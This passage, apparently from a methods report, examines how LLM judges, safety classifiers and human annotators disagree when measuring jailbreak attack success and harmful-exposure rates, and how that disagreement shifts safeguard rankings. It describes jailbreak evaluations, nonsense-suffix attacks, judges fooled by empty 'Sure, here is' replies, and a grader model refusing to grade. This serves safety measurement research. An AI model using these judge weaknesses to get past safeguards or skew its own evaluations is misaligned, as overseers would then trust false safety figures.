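| --- | --- | --- |
| All three flag | 8 (0.4%) | 0.38% |
| At least two flag | 20 (1.0%) | 0.98% |
| At least one flags | 60 (3.0%) | 2.98% |

The judge's labels are the same in every row, and so is its raw rate of 2.88%. That rate is nearly three times too high by the majority rule and almost exactly right by the any-flag rule. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give nearly the same three results, because people's labels also determine which of the judge's flags count towards its TPR and which towards its FPR.

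A correction can therefore remove the difference between a judge and a chosen standard of harm, but it can't show that the standard is right. Someone who disputes the reference labels has the same reason to dispute the corrected rate.

### Eight evaluators, one set of responses

Many researchers who use judges never say which standard they mean. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming from major conferences and research libraries, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Of the 76, only five developed their own definition of harm, 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left it to the model doing the evaluation, and 23 (30%) gave no definition. Some papers combined approaches.

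The researchers then tested how much the choice of evaluator matters. They used two attacks on two older open models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, with the same 520 harmful requests each time, and ran the 2,080 responses through eight evaluators from the literature. One counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of 37 typical refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry". Three are safety classifiers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and the classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks and defences. The other four are different prompts for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

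For the weaker attack, the first author also labelled all 1,040 responses under a written guideline and called 48 of them successful. Measured success ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% across the evaluators and the two models, compared with 4.2% and 5.0% by the human labels. The paper's counts of misses and false alarms make it possible to work out each evaluator's error rates for the two models together:

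| Evaluator | TPR | FPR | Measured success | Kappa with the human labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal phrases | 85% | 2.7% | 6.5% | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI moderation | 27% | 4.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 67% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, scale, criteria | 85% | 2.4% | 6.3% | 0.71 |
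| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 79% | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, criteria | 81% | 0.8% | 4.5% | 0.81 |

The human labels give an overall rate of 4.6%. GPT-4o, when given a scale but no criteria, produces the same rate because its errors cancel out: it missed 16 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 16 failed ones. A judge's rate can therefore match the human rate even when many of its labels differ from the human labels. OpenAI's moderation service has by far the lowest kappa, yet its rate is closer to the human rate than Llama Guard's is.

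All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, and nearly all of these were failed attacks. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 responses that the human annotator called successful, so the evaluators disagreed on most of the cases that determine the rate.

Some of these disputes arise from different definitions of success. Success can mean that the model did what the user requested or that its output could cause harm. When Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, Llama Guard and OpenAI's service flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one of the GPT-4o judges treated it as parody. The guideline for human annotators used both definitions. For serious requests, such as those about weapons, steps towards the goal counted as success even if they wouldn't work, but fake news counted only if it could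 cause harm.

Other disputes come from plain errors. OpenAI's service, which checks only the response, flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. With one prompt, GPT-4o scores harm from 1 to 5, and counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

Two evaluators ranked the models in opposite orders. The HarmBench classifier found Llama-2 more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI's service found Llama-3 more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%). The human labels showed little difference between the models, and the other six evaluators put them within one percentage point of each other. The HarmBench result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so only the OpenAI result has solid statistical support. The OpenAI result is also easier to explain, because the service wrongly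 flagged 34 of Llama-3's responses, 32 of which appear to have been refusals.

Large differences were much more robust. Every evaluator rated the stronger attack far above the weaker one, by between 58 and 91 percentage points.

The human labels come from one person, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth. The TPRs are also rough because they are based on only 48 successes. If we used this person's labels to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the same 1,040 responses, all eight evaluators would have a corrected rate of exactly 4.6%, but only because the correction would hold them all to one person's standard.

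### Do a judge's error rates carry over?

A judge's TPR and FPR also depend on the responses being judged, so they can't be measured once and used everywhere. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares four judges with human labels in two settings. The HarmBench classifier's kappa was 0.64 in one setting and 0.80 in the other, and ShieldLM's rose from 0.34 to 0.57. The samples were small, so chance may explain part of the change.

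The definition of success can have a larger effect. With the StrongREJECT prompt, a judge scores whether a response refuses and how convincing and specific it is. In *JailMeter* (2026), which compares eight evaluation methods on one dataset, StrongREJECT had a true positive rate of only 26%. The paper attributes this to abstract criteria that make the judge too cautious. Yet when Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested four existing judge prompts with GPT-4o in *HarmMetric Eval*, StrongREJECT performed best.

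Yang and colleagues call a response harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. For each harmful request, they collected four harmful responses and eight harmless ones, including refusals, answers to other questions and empty promises. They scored nearly 20 evaluators from 0 to 1 on whether they rated the harmful responses above the harmless ones. StrongREJECT scored 0.75. The best existing method was ROUGE, which scored 0.82. ROUGE is an old measure that counts how many words from a reference answer reappear in the response.

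This isn't a good reason to replace judges with a word-overlap measure like ROUGE. ROUGE needs a sample harmful answer for every request, which nobody has for ordinary traffic. The scoring of evaluators is also harsh, since an evaluator can lose all credit for a request by misrating one response.

The language-model judges all tended to give high harm scores to responses such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it. One judge gave these responses an average of 0.96 out of 1, although its instructions were to treat them as harmless. Many safety classifiers made the same mistake. If a safeguard lets a model start an answer but stops it before any harmful detail, such a judge could report that the safeguard had failed.

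The researchers also trained their own classifier, which scored 0.90 on their benchmark, compared with 0.44 for the HarmBench classifier. But on labels that the HarmBench team had collected from people using a different definition of harm, the two classifiers performed almost equally, matching the human labels 82.9% and 82.5% of the time.

### Whose views does a judge reflect?

Most of these tests use one label per response as the reference. DICES-350, the set of provocative chatbot conversations, has many labels for each conversation, so it can show whether a judge agrees with some people more than others. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) had five language models rate the 350 conversations and compared the ratings with the labels of 112 annotators.

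GPT-4's yes-or-no labels had a correlation of 0.59 with the flag share. The median annotator's labels had a correlation of 0.51, so GPT-4 predicted the views of the whole pool better than most individual annotators did. But the average of three randomly chosen people did better, at 0.72. On this evidence, GPT-4 could replace one annotator but not a small panel. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

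GPT-4 and the majority of annotators disagreed on 48 conversations. In 27 of these, most annotators chose "unsafe" and GPT-4's label was "safe". The user had usually asked for medical, legal or other personal advice, and many annotators objected even to a bland answer. In the other 21, GPT-4's label was "unsafe" and most annotators chose "safe", often because the chatbot had used a stereotype or failed to condemn a hateful remark. Because the two kinds of disagreement nearly cancel out, GPT-4's rate would be less than two points below the majority's, but the conversations it counted would involve more bias and less unwelcome advice.

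Movva and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not match any ethnic or gender group's ratings significantly better or worse than expected by chance. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 matches all groups equally well, because the groups were so small that only a large difference would have been detectable. For Latine women, any correlation between 0.44 and 0.64 would have been consistent with chance. GPT-4's agreement with individual annotators often varied as much within a group as across the whole pool.

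GPT-4 was also asked to predict which of two ethnic groups would find a conversation more unsafe. It couldn't do this for any of the three pairs of groups tested. Anyone who wants to know how Black and White annotators differ can't rely on a model like this one to predict it.

Language models also disagree with one another. Oesterling and colleagues had five of them label responses about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Each pair gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the items, and even models from the same family disagreed. The two judges in *X-AgentRed* must have disagreed more often, on about 30% of one model's scenarios, because counting scenarios flagged by either judge gave a harmful rate about 30 percentage points higher than counting only those flagged by both.

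Oesterling and colleagues estimate that having different people relabel BeaverTails could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels. They assume that people disagree at least as often as the models do, which earlier studies support, but they tested the models on only one category of harm. The dataset also lacked detailed guidelines, and a precise policy might reduce the disagreement. We also can't infer how far a harmful exposure rate would move from a disagreement of 10% to 20%, because two judges that disagree on 20% of items could report the same rate or rates as much as 20 points apart.

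Using several judges helps when they make different mistakes, but not when they share the same one, such as flagging empty promises. High agreement among judges is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, especially if the models had similar training.

### Choosing the judge that agrees most

Developers usually choose a judge by comparing several candidates with human labels and picking the one that agrees most. Guerdan and colleagues show how this can select the wrong judge. In their model of labelling, one person can find both "yes" and "no" reasonable.

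Suppose a platform wants to count every response that most people could reasonably call harmful. Among 100 responses, everyone calls ten harmful. Another 30 could reasonably be called either harmful or not harmful, and people who have to choose one answer say "not harmful". Judge A flags only the ten, while judge B flags all 40. Judge A agrees with the recorded labels on all 100 and judge B on only 70, so A does better on the usual test. But A gives a rate of 10%, and the rate the platform wants to measure is 40%.

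Guerdan and colleagues used commercial language models as judges on tasks such as rating toxicity or factual consistency. The models answered in two formats, either choosing one answer or listing every answer they judged reasonable. For each common measure of agreement with people, the researchers picked the judge that scored highest, then tested how well it decided which outputs to block and how well it estimated the share of outputs with a given property. The second task is the same as measuring a harmful exposure rate.

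*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods of choosing a machine judge. The usual method compares the single answers that people and judges are forced to choose, while the better method compares the sets of answers they rate as reasonable. In this early version of the study, which used five models and one toxicity dataset, the usual method chose a judge that performed 34% worse than the one chosen by the better method. The final version covers 11 tasks and nine models and puts the gap at up to 31%.

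In one task, models judged whether summaries were fluent. A common measure of agreement favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. On another task, the usual method picked the best judge.

The 31% figure is the worst case, and it depends on how often the researchers assumed that someone who answered "no" would also have accepted "yes". The more often they assumed this, the less reliable the usual methods became. The result also assumes that the aim is to count what people find reasonable. If a platform wants to know what people say when they have to choose, judge A in the example is the right one.

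For existing datasets, Guerdan and colleagues suggest having people label a small sample again, giving both a single choice and every reasonable answer. In their experiments, 100 such items were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete information.

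## When does disagreement change which safeguard looks safer?

A company choosing between two safeguards may only need to know which one leaves less harm, not the exact rate of harmful exposure. If a strict annotator pool raised both rates by the same amount, the choice would not change. But the ranking can change when the safeguards let through different kinds of content, or when a judge makes different mistakes on each.

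### Two safeguards, one set of labels

Suppose a company tests two filters on the 1,000 exposures that ten annotators labelled in the earlier example. Each filter replaces whatever it blocks with a harmless message. Safeguard A blocks only the worst content, while Safeguard B blocks most of the milder content but none of the worst.

| Annotators who flag the exposure | No safeguard | Left by A | Left by B |
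| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| 6 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The same annotator labels can make either safeguard look safer, depending on how they are combined. By majority vote, A looks safer, with a rate of 1.0% against 2.5% for B. If one flag is enough to count an exposure as harmful, B looks safer, with 3.5% against 8.0%. B also looks safer on mean flag share, with 2.2% against 2.6%, because the 70 milder exposures that A leaves count as much as 20 exposures flagged by every annotator (40 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.4).

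The rate curves show where the ranking changes:

| Threshold t | Rule in this range | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0, up to 0.2 | Any flag | 8.0% | 3.5% |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.4 | At least four flags | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.6 | Majority vote | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Above 0.6, up to 1 | Unanimity | 0% | 1.0% |

If one safeguard's curve is never above the other's, its rate is at least as low at every threshold. Its mean flag share is also at least as low, because the mean is the area under the curve. The same holds for any scoring rule that never lowers an exposure's score when more people flag it, because such a rule is a weighted average of thresholds. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. If the curves cross, at least two thresholds give opposite rankings, and someone has to decide which rule fits the purpose.

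Here the curves cross at 0.4. If the company improved B so that it also stopped the ten worst exposures and five more of those with six flags, B's curve would run 2.0%, 1.5%, 1.0% and 0%. It would never be above A's, so the company could choose B without settling on a threshold.

The test requires several labels per exposure. It doesn't cover rules that depend on who flagged an exposure, such as Dawid and Skene's method, which gives some annotators more weight than others.

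### Two groups of annotators

Suppose two groups of people label the exposures that each safeguard lets through:

| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First group's rate | 2% | 3% |
| Second group's rate | 6% | 4% |

The first group sees less harm with A and the second sees less with B. If the first group has a share w of the total weight, the combined rates are

A: 2w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 4w

B: 3w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − w

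A's rate is lower than B's only when 6 − 4w is less than 4 − w, so the first group's weight, w, must be more than two thirds. With equal weights, B has the lower rate, at 3.5% compared with A's 4.0%. If the first group makes up 80% of the pool, A has the lower rate, at 2.8% compared with B's 3.2%. The company could therefore change which safeguard looks safer by recruiting different annotators, even if every annotator worked carefully.

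When one safeguard has the lower rate in every group, no set of weights can reverse the ranking as long as both safeguards get the same weights. Suppose B's rates were 3% and 7%, so that A was better in both groups. If the first group made up a quarter of the pool that labelled A but three quarters of the pool that labelled B, A's overall rate would be 5% and B's 4%. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, and the company can avoid it by having the same pool label both.

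### Comparing like with like

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the measured rates must be valid measurements of those quantities (measurement validity).

They explain the first condition with a medical trial. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would not show that the new drug was better, however many patients took part. The same problem arises when comparing a majority-vote rate for one safeguard with an any-flag rate for another.

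Safeguards also need to be compared using the same number of attempts per request, as the jailbreak with 392 tries per request showed. An earlier evaluation of Llama 2 7B, with one response per request, found that plain harmful requests succeeded 31% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each, using a slightly different judge and a setting that made the responses more random, and got at least one success on 83% of them. A safeguard tested with a single attempt could easily look better than a stronger one tested with 50.

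Two rates can meet the first condition and fail the second. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems, each with a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it gives them average rates of 46% and 60%. For 100 responses from each system, those figures imply the following counts:

| | First system | Second system |
| --- | --- | --- |
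| Harmful responses flagged | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Total errors | 12 + 8 = 20 | 5 + 15 = 20 |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 20 errors on each system, but most are misses on the first, which lower the measured rate, and false alarms on the second, which raise it. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this pattern, called differential error.

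A judge's errors are much less likely to distort a ranking when its error rates are the same for both safeguards. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. As long as the judge flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones, it can badly misestimate each safeguard's rate of harm and still, on average, rank the two correctly.

A correction can also fail when the judge's error rates differ between systems. With separate error rates for each system, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 50% for both. If a project instead estimated a single TPR and FPR from all 200 responses, it would use 83% and 23%, and the corrected rates would be about 38% and 62%. The false gap would grow from 14 to 23 percentage points. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack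 method.

When harm is rare, a small difference in false alarms can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose one system has a true harm rate of 1% and another 0.5%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses from both. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses from the first system and 2% from the second, the measured rates will be about 1.9% and 2.4%, so the second system will look worse even though its true rate is half that of the first.

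Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that such errors occur in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges often mislabeled Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. Errors can also vary by attack method. Some jailbreaks append nonsense strings to a request, which may cause a model to ramble, and common judges sometimes count the rambling as a successful attack.

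*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tests a prompt-based safeguard against unsafe overconfidence in clinical language models. Two judges, GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5, labelled the same 3,534 responses and agreed on only 67%. Of the responses they disagreed on, GPT-5.4-nano flagged 1,147 and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 15.

The safeguard lowered the unsafe rate under both judges, by 24.7 percentage points under the first and 13.1 under the second. Comparisons between models depend much more on the judge. GPT-5.4-nano gave Gemini 3.5 Flash an unsafe rate 54 points higher than Claude Sonnet 5 did, but gave Grok 4.3 a rate only about 5 points higher. If Claude Sonnet 5 had given both models the same rate, these gaps would have put them about 49 points apart under GPT-5.4-nano.

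This may be differential error by GPT-5.4-nano, or Gemini 3.5 Flash may give more borderline answers than Grok 4.3. In that case, a strict judge and a lenient one would disagree about Gemini's answers more often even if each applied its own standard perfectly. Telling these explanations apart would take reference labels for both models' answers under one written standard.

### Do rankings change in practice?

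Rankings tend to change when safeguards or models have similar harmful rates. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judge prompt, all with the same definition of harm. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applied every version to six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt's wording.

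The rankings varied much less. Zhang compared them with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. The average was 0.89. Six models form 15 pairs, so on average the rankings from two versions of the prompt differed in the order of less than one pair. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 versions, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for it. Most reversals were in the middle of the ranking. For example, GLM-5 had a rate of 7.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 5.8% under one version, while under another they had 15.0% and 16.8%.

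Most of the movement came from copyright, a contested category. The harmful rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, compared with at most 5.4 points for any other category. Copyright made up a quarter of the requests, so it could move the average rate by about 10 points, while all the other categories together could move it by less than 3. A company that doesn't care about copyright could drop those requests and get a much steadier measurement.

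When Zhang spread the prompts over three judge models, average tau fell to 0.74, which means that about two pairs were in a different order. That design doesn't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the wording. Zhang also had no human labels, so the study shows that the prompts give different results but not which prompt is closest to the intended standard.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) also found that classifiers agreed more about trends than about levels. They tested retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model receives documents to draw on when it answers. Five models answered harmful questions with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic, and with random safe documents. Three safety classifiers then labelled the responses. LlamaGuard flagged 14%, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%, and kappa between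 pairs of classifiers ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. Averaged over many responses, the trends were generally consistent across classifiers.

Similar overall rates concealed large differences between types of harm:

| Share of responses flagged | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |

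Suppose a company has equal numbers of responses about cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and can afford a filter for only one topic. If each filter removed every response on its topic, the cyberattack filter would leave fewer responses flagged by LlamaGuard or WildGuard, but the chemical weapons filter would leave fewer flagged by ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma would still flag 16.5% of the original responses after the cyberattack filter, compared with 2.1% after the chemical weapons filter. The study's consistent trends therefore don't guarantee a consistent ranking of safeguards for different harms.

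In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) compared seven safeguards and checked the comparison against a person's labels. They attacked Vicuna-7B, an older open model, behind each safeguard in turn and used a language model to grade which attacks succeeded. With no safeguard, 74% of attacks succeeded. A guard model, which classifies requests and responses, cut this to 3%. A method that queries the model on several slightly scrambled copies of a request and takes a vote cut it to 65%. The other five safeguards left the rate between 72% and 75%.

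The grader sometimes refused to grade a response, mostly after a successful attack. This happened on 25 to 33 of the 300 attempts against each of the six weaker safeguards, and never with the guard model. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered most of the other safeguards' rates by 7 to 9 points but left the guard model's at 3%. This would have made the guard model's advantage look smaller. Alotaibi and Ahmed had a second grader label these responses instead.

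One of the two researchers then labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. Most were difficult cases, where the grader had refused or given different answers when asked repeatedly. Of 2,400 results, using the human labels changed 153 to a successful attack and 60 to a failed one. Each safeguard's attack success rate rose by 0 to 6 points.

Alotaibi and Ahmed report that the study's main verdict didn't change. The verdict was that no pair of safeguards could be shown to fail on the same requests more often than two separate runs of the attack succeed on the same requests with no safeguard. This doesn't rank the safeguards. A shift of 6 points is far too small to remove the guard model's lead, but large enough to reorder the five safeguards between 72% and 75%, whose differences could be due to chance anyway. A full relabelling might move the rates further, because the researcher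 disagreed with the grader on 17 of 80 responses that the grader had labelled consistently, and nobody rechecked most responses of that kind. The choice of attack mattered more than the labels for the guard model, which let through 19% of attacks from a second method.

The same pattern appears in a guardrail test from *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026). Four judges labelled the same stored responses, and all agreed on which of two attack conditions had the higher success rate. They disagreed about how high the rates were, partly because they differed in how they treated code that had a working structure but no harmful content. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which presents a defence against jailbreaks, reports only moderate correlations between judges and warns that an improvement under one judge may not hold under another. An earlier study by Wan and colleagues found both a reversal in the order of two models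 and full agreement about which attack was stronger.

### When the benchmark labels change

Many comparisons of safeguards use public benchmarks with existing labels. Relabelling a benchmark can change which items count as harmful while leaving the share of harmful items almost unchanged. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six university students label 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset for training and testing guardrails. Their labels changed 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe, so the share labelled harmful rose by only 2.9 percentage points.

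The ranking of two filters depends on which prompts changed label. Suppose one filter mainly lets through prompts whose label changed from harmful to safe, and another mainly lets through prompts whose label changed from safe to harmful. The first filter's measured rate of harmful exposure will fall and the second's will rise, possibly by enough to reverse their order.

The 27.5% is not an error rate for WildGuardMix, because Ferrao and colleagues deliberately picked prompts that their own classifiers were unsure about. Of these prompts, 70% were adversarial, meaning they were written to disguise what the user wanted. The students also disagreed fairly often (kappa 0.55), so another group might change some of the labels back. There is modest evidence that the new labels are better. A classifier trained on them scored 0.811 on other safety data, versus 0.800 for one trained on the original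 labels of the same prompts.

Relabeling only the items that one system got wrong is riskier. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report by a guardrail's developers, reviews the guardrail's remaining benchmark failures and concludes that most of the apparent misses were labeling errors in the benchmarks. That may well be true, but such a review can only improve the system's score.

Suppose two guardrails each disagree with a benchmark's labels on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and in each case half of those labels are wrong. If the developers of one guardrail review its failures, they will find 50 wrong labels and report 50 errors, while the other guardrail's reported count stays at 100. They will also miss any wrong labels that their guardrail matched. If there are 30 of these, its true number of errors is 80. For a fair comparison, the same people would have to review a random sample of all the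 prompts, or every prompt on which the guardrails disagree, without knowing which guardrail gave which answer.

Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, audited benchmark labels with their own tool, in which language models debate whether a response breaks a written policy. They found responses labelled safe that, in their view, broke the policy. One convincing example explained how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. In another, a chatbot cheerfully offered to write fake news that would cause panic, but the excerpt contains no fake news. They call this response unsafe because the policy forbids encouraging or endorsing crimes. *HarmMetric Eval* treats empty promises as harmless, so under its definition the original label would be correct. The audit is useful for finding labels to discuss, but it began with cases where the tool disagreed with the benchmark, and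 it gives no error rate.

### Wrongly blocked content

A filter that blocks everything has a harmful exposure rate of zero, so a comparison of safeguards must also count the harmless content each one blocks. Both counts depend on the labels. If an item's label changes from harmful to harmless, a safeguard that let it through has one fewer error, and a safeguard that blocked it has one more.

In the running example, A blocked ten exposures with six flags and ten with ten flags. B blocked 35 exposures with two flags, 25 with four and five with six. Suppose neither touched the 900 exposures that nobody flagged. With mean flag share, blocking an exposure that 20% of annotators flag counts as 0.8 of a wrongful block:

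| Rule | Harm left by A | Harm left by B | Wrongly blocked by A | Wrongly blocked by B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 10 | 25 | 0 | 60 |
| Mean flag share | 26 | 22 | 4 | 45 |
| Any flag | 80 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

B's supporters could count its remaining harm by majority vote and its wrongful blocks by the any-flag rule. They would then report that B leaves 25 harmful exposures and blocks nothing wrongly, which isn't true under either rule. They would be treating the 60 milder exposures that B blocked as harmful when judging whether B was right to block them, and as harmless when measuring how much harm there was. Using the same labels and rule for both columns prevents this.

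Counting wrongful blocks as well as remaining harm can also change which safeguard looks better. Measured by mean flag share, B leaves slightly less harm than A, but its remaining harm and wrongful blocks total 67, compared with 30 for A. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, A is the better choice.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu compared language models as content moderators on the same items with the same labels, about half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B missed 8% of the harmful items and Qwen2.5-32B missed 9%, so Llama would look slightly better in a test that measured only missed harm. But Llama also flagged 85% of the harmless items, compared with 19% for Qwen. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones.

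Hu combines the two error rates into one cost:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of content that is harmful, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If misses and false alarms are equally bad (λ = 1) and 1% of content is harmful, OLMo's loss is 0.10 and Qwen's is 0.19. OLMo does better because there is so little harmful content to miss. If 25% of content is harmful, Qwen does better, with a loss of 0.16 to OLMo's 0.21.

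The value of π depends on the aggregation rule. Among the 1,000 exposures before any filtering, 3% are harmful by majority vote and 10% if one flag is enough. Suppose a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, and both moderators keep the error rates Hu measured. OLMo then has the lower loss at 3% (0.18 against 0.19), but Qwen does at 10% (0.21 against 0.36).

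## How many items and annotators does a reliable rate need?

A company that repeats a measurement with new items and new annotators will get a somewhat different rate, even if the safeguard, the guideline and the aggregation rule stay the same. Labelling more items does not reduce the variation due to the choice of annotators, so a rate based on thousands of items and five annotators can be much less reliable than the number of items suggests.

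### The variance of a rate

Suppose the same K annotators label all N items, and the rate is the mean flag share. The rate will vary between repetitions because some items attract more flags than others and some annotators are stricter than others. Individual labels also vary in ways that neither explains, such as Ana's objection to one particular joke. The variance of the rate is

item variance ÷ N + annotator variance ÷ K + residual variance ÷ (N × K)

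An annotator's strictness affects every label they give, so extra items just repeat it. Only extra annotators average it out.

Take standard deviations of 0.3 for items, 0.1 for annotators and 0.3 for the residual, with 1,000 items and five annotators:

0.3² ÷ 1,000 + 0.1² ÷ 5 + 0.3² ÷ 5,000 = 0.00009 + 0.002 + 0.000018 = 0.002108

The square root, about 0.046, is the standard error, so the measured rate will typically be off by about 4.6 percentage points. Doubling the items to 2,000 lowers this only to about 4.5 points, and even an unlimited number of items would leave it there. Doubling the annotators to ten takes the same number of extra labels and lowers it to 3.3 points.

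For yes-or-no labels, the three variances add up to p(1 − p), where p is the rate. Here they add up to 0.19, so the rate is about 25%, which is plausible for a set of provocative conversations but far too high for ordinary traffic. If the rate is 1% and annotators' own rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, five annotators contribute a standard error of 0.22 points. The choice of views contributes at most 0.31 points with 1,000 views and 0.1 with 10,000. More views help a lot at first, but beyond about 2,000, the annotators contribute more error than the choice of views.

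The formula treats the annotators as a random sample from a larger pool. If a company only wants to know the rate its current team would produce, it can drop the annotator term, and the standard error in the first example falls to 1.0 point.

### How ordinary methods miss the annotators

Researchers often estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing data, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies. In the first example, the correct standard error is 4.6 points. A bootstrap that resamples the 5,000 labels as if they were independent gives 0.6, and one that averages the five labels on each item and then resamples only the items gives 1.0.

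Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, calculates the size of this mistake for data in which many people rate many things. In Netflix's collection of 100 million film ratings, resampling individual ratings would understate the variance due to films by a factor of about 56,000. The pigeonhole bootstrap resamples films and raters separately and keeps the ratings that the sampled raters gave the sampled films. It slightly overstates the variance in large datasets, but with only five annotators it understates the variance due to annotators by a fifth on average.

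Owen also gives a formula for projects in which each person labels only some of the items. If everyone does an equal share, the annotator variance is divided by the total number of people in the project, not by the number who label each item. Here are some ways to spend 5,000 labels, using the standard deviations from the first example:

| Labels per item | Items | People in the project | Standard error |
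| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5 | 4.6 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 50 | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 500 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 500 | 50 | 2.0 points |
| 1 | 5,000 | 50 | 1.5 points |

Spreading the same work over 50 people instead of five reduces the error by more than half. Uneven workloads undo part of the gain. If one of the 50 labels all 1,000 items and the others share the remaining 4,000 labels, the annotator error is the same as if 19 people had shared the work equally.

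### What cancels in a comparison

Suppose two safeguards are compared, and a separate team of five annotators labels the output of each. If annotators' individual rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, differences in strictness between the teams contribute a standard error of √(2 × 0.1² ÷ 5), or 6.3 points, to the gap between the measured rates. Two equally good safeguards could therefore appear ten points apart.

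If the same five people label the outputs of two safeguards, their strictness doesn't affect the difference between the two rates, because it raises both equally. Testing both safeguards on the same prompts also tends to cancel the effect of how provocative the prompts are.

Subtracting one safeguard's rate from the other's doesn't remove annotators' disagreement about the gap between them. Ana's rate may be four percentage points lower with the first safeguard than with the second, while Ben's is two points higher. If these gaps have a standard deviation of four points, the average gap across five annotators has a standard error of 4 ÷ √5 = 1.8 points from this disagreement alone, however many items they label.

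In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three people rated the emoji summaries that eight language models wrote for 290 Bangla sentences. Each person rated every summary from 1 to 5, for a total of 6,960 ratings. The annotators' average ratings were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. Because they all rated the same summaries, these differences in generosity cancel when comparing models, but the annotators also disagreed about which models were better.

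Of the 28 pairs of models, 19 differed significantly when the 290 sentences were treated as the sample, but none did when the three annotators were. A test across only three people has little power, so the second result doesn't show that the models are equally good. But the ranking did depend heavily on the annotators. Leaving out one annotator changed the top-ranked model in two of three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku's rank ranged from first to last.

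Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a conventionally reliable ranking would take 27 annotators, and that three would not be enough however many sentences were used. The estimate of 27 is probably too low, because there may be very little real difference between the models. Their average scores varied no more than they could by chance from the choice of three annotators. But people may agree more about harm than about emojis, especially with a detailed policy, so a safety project shouldn't adopt the number.

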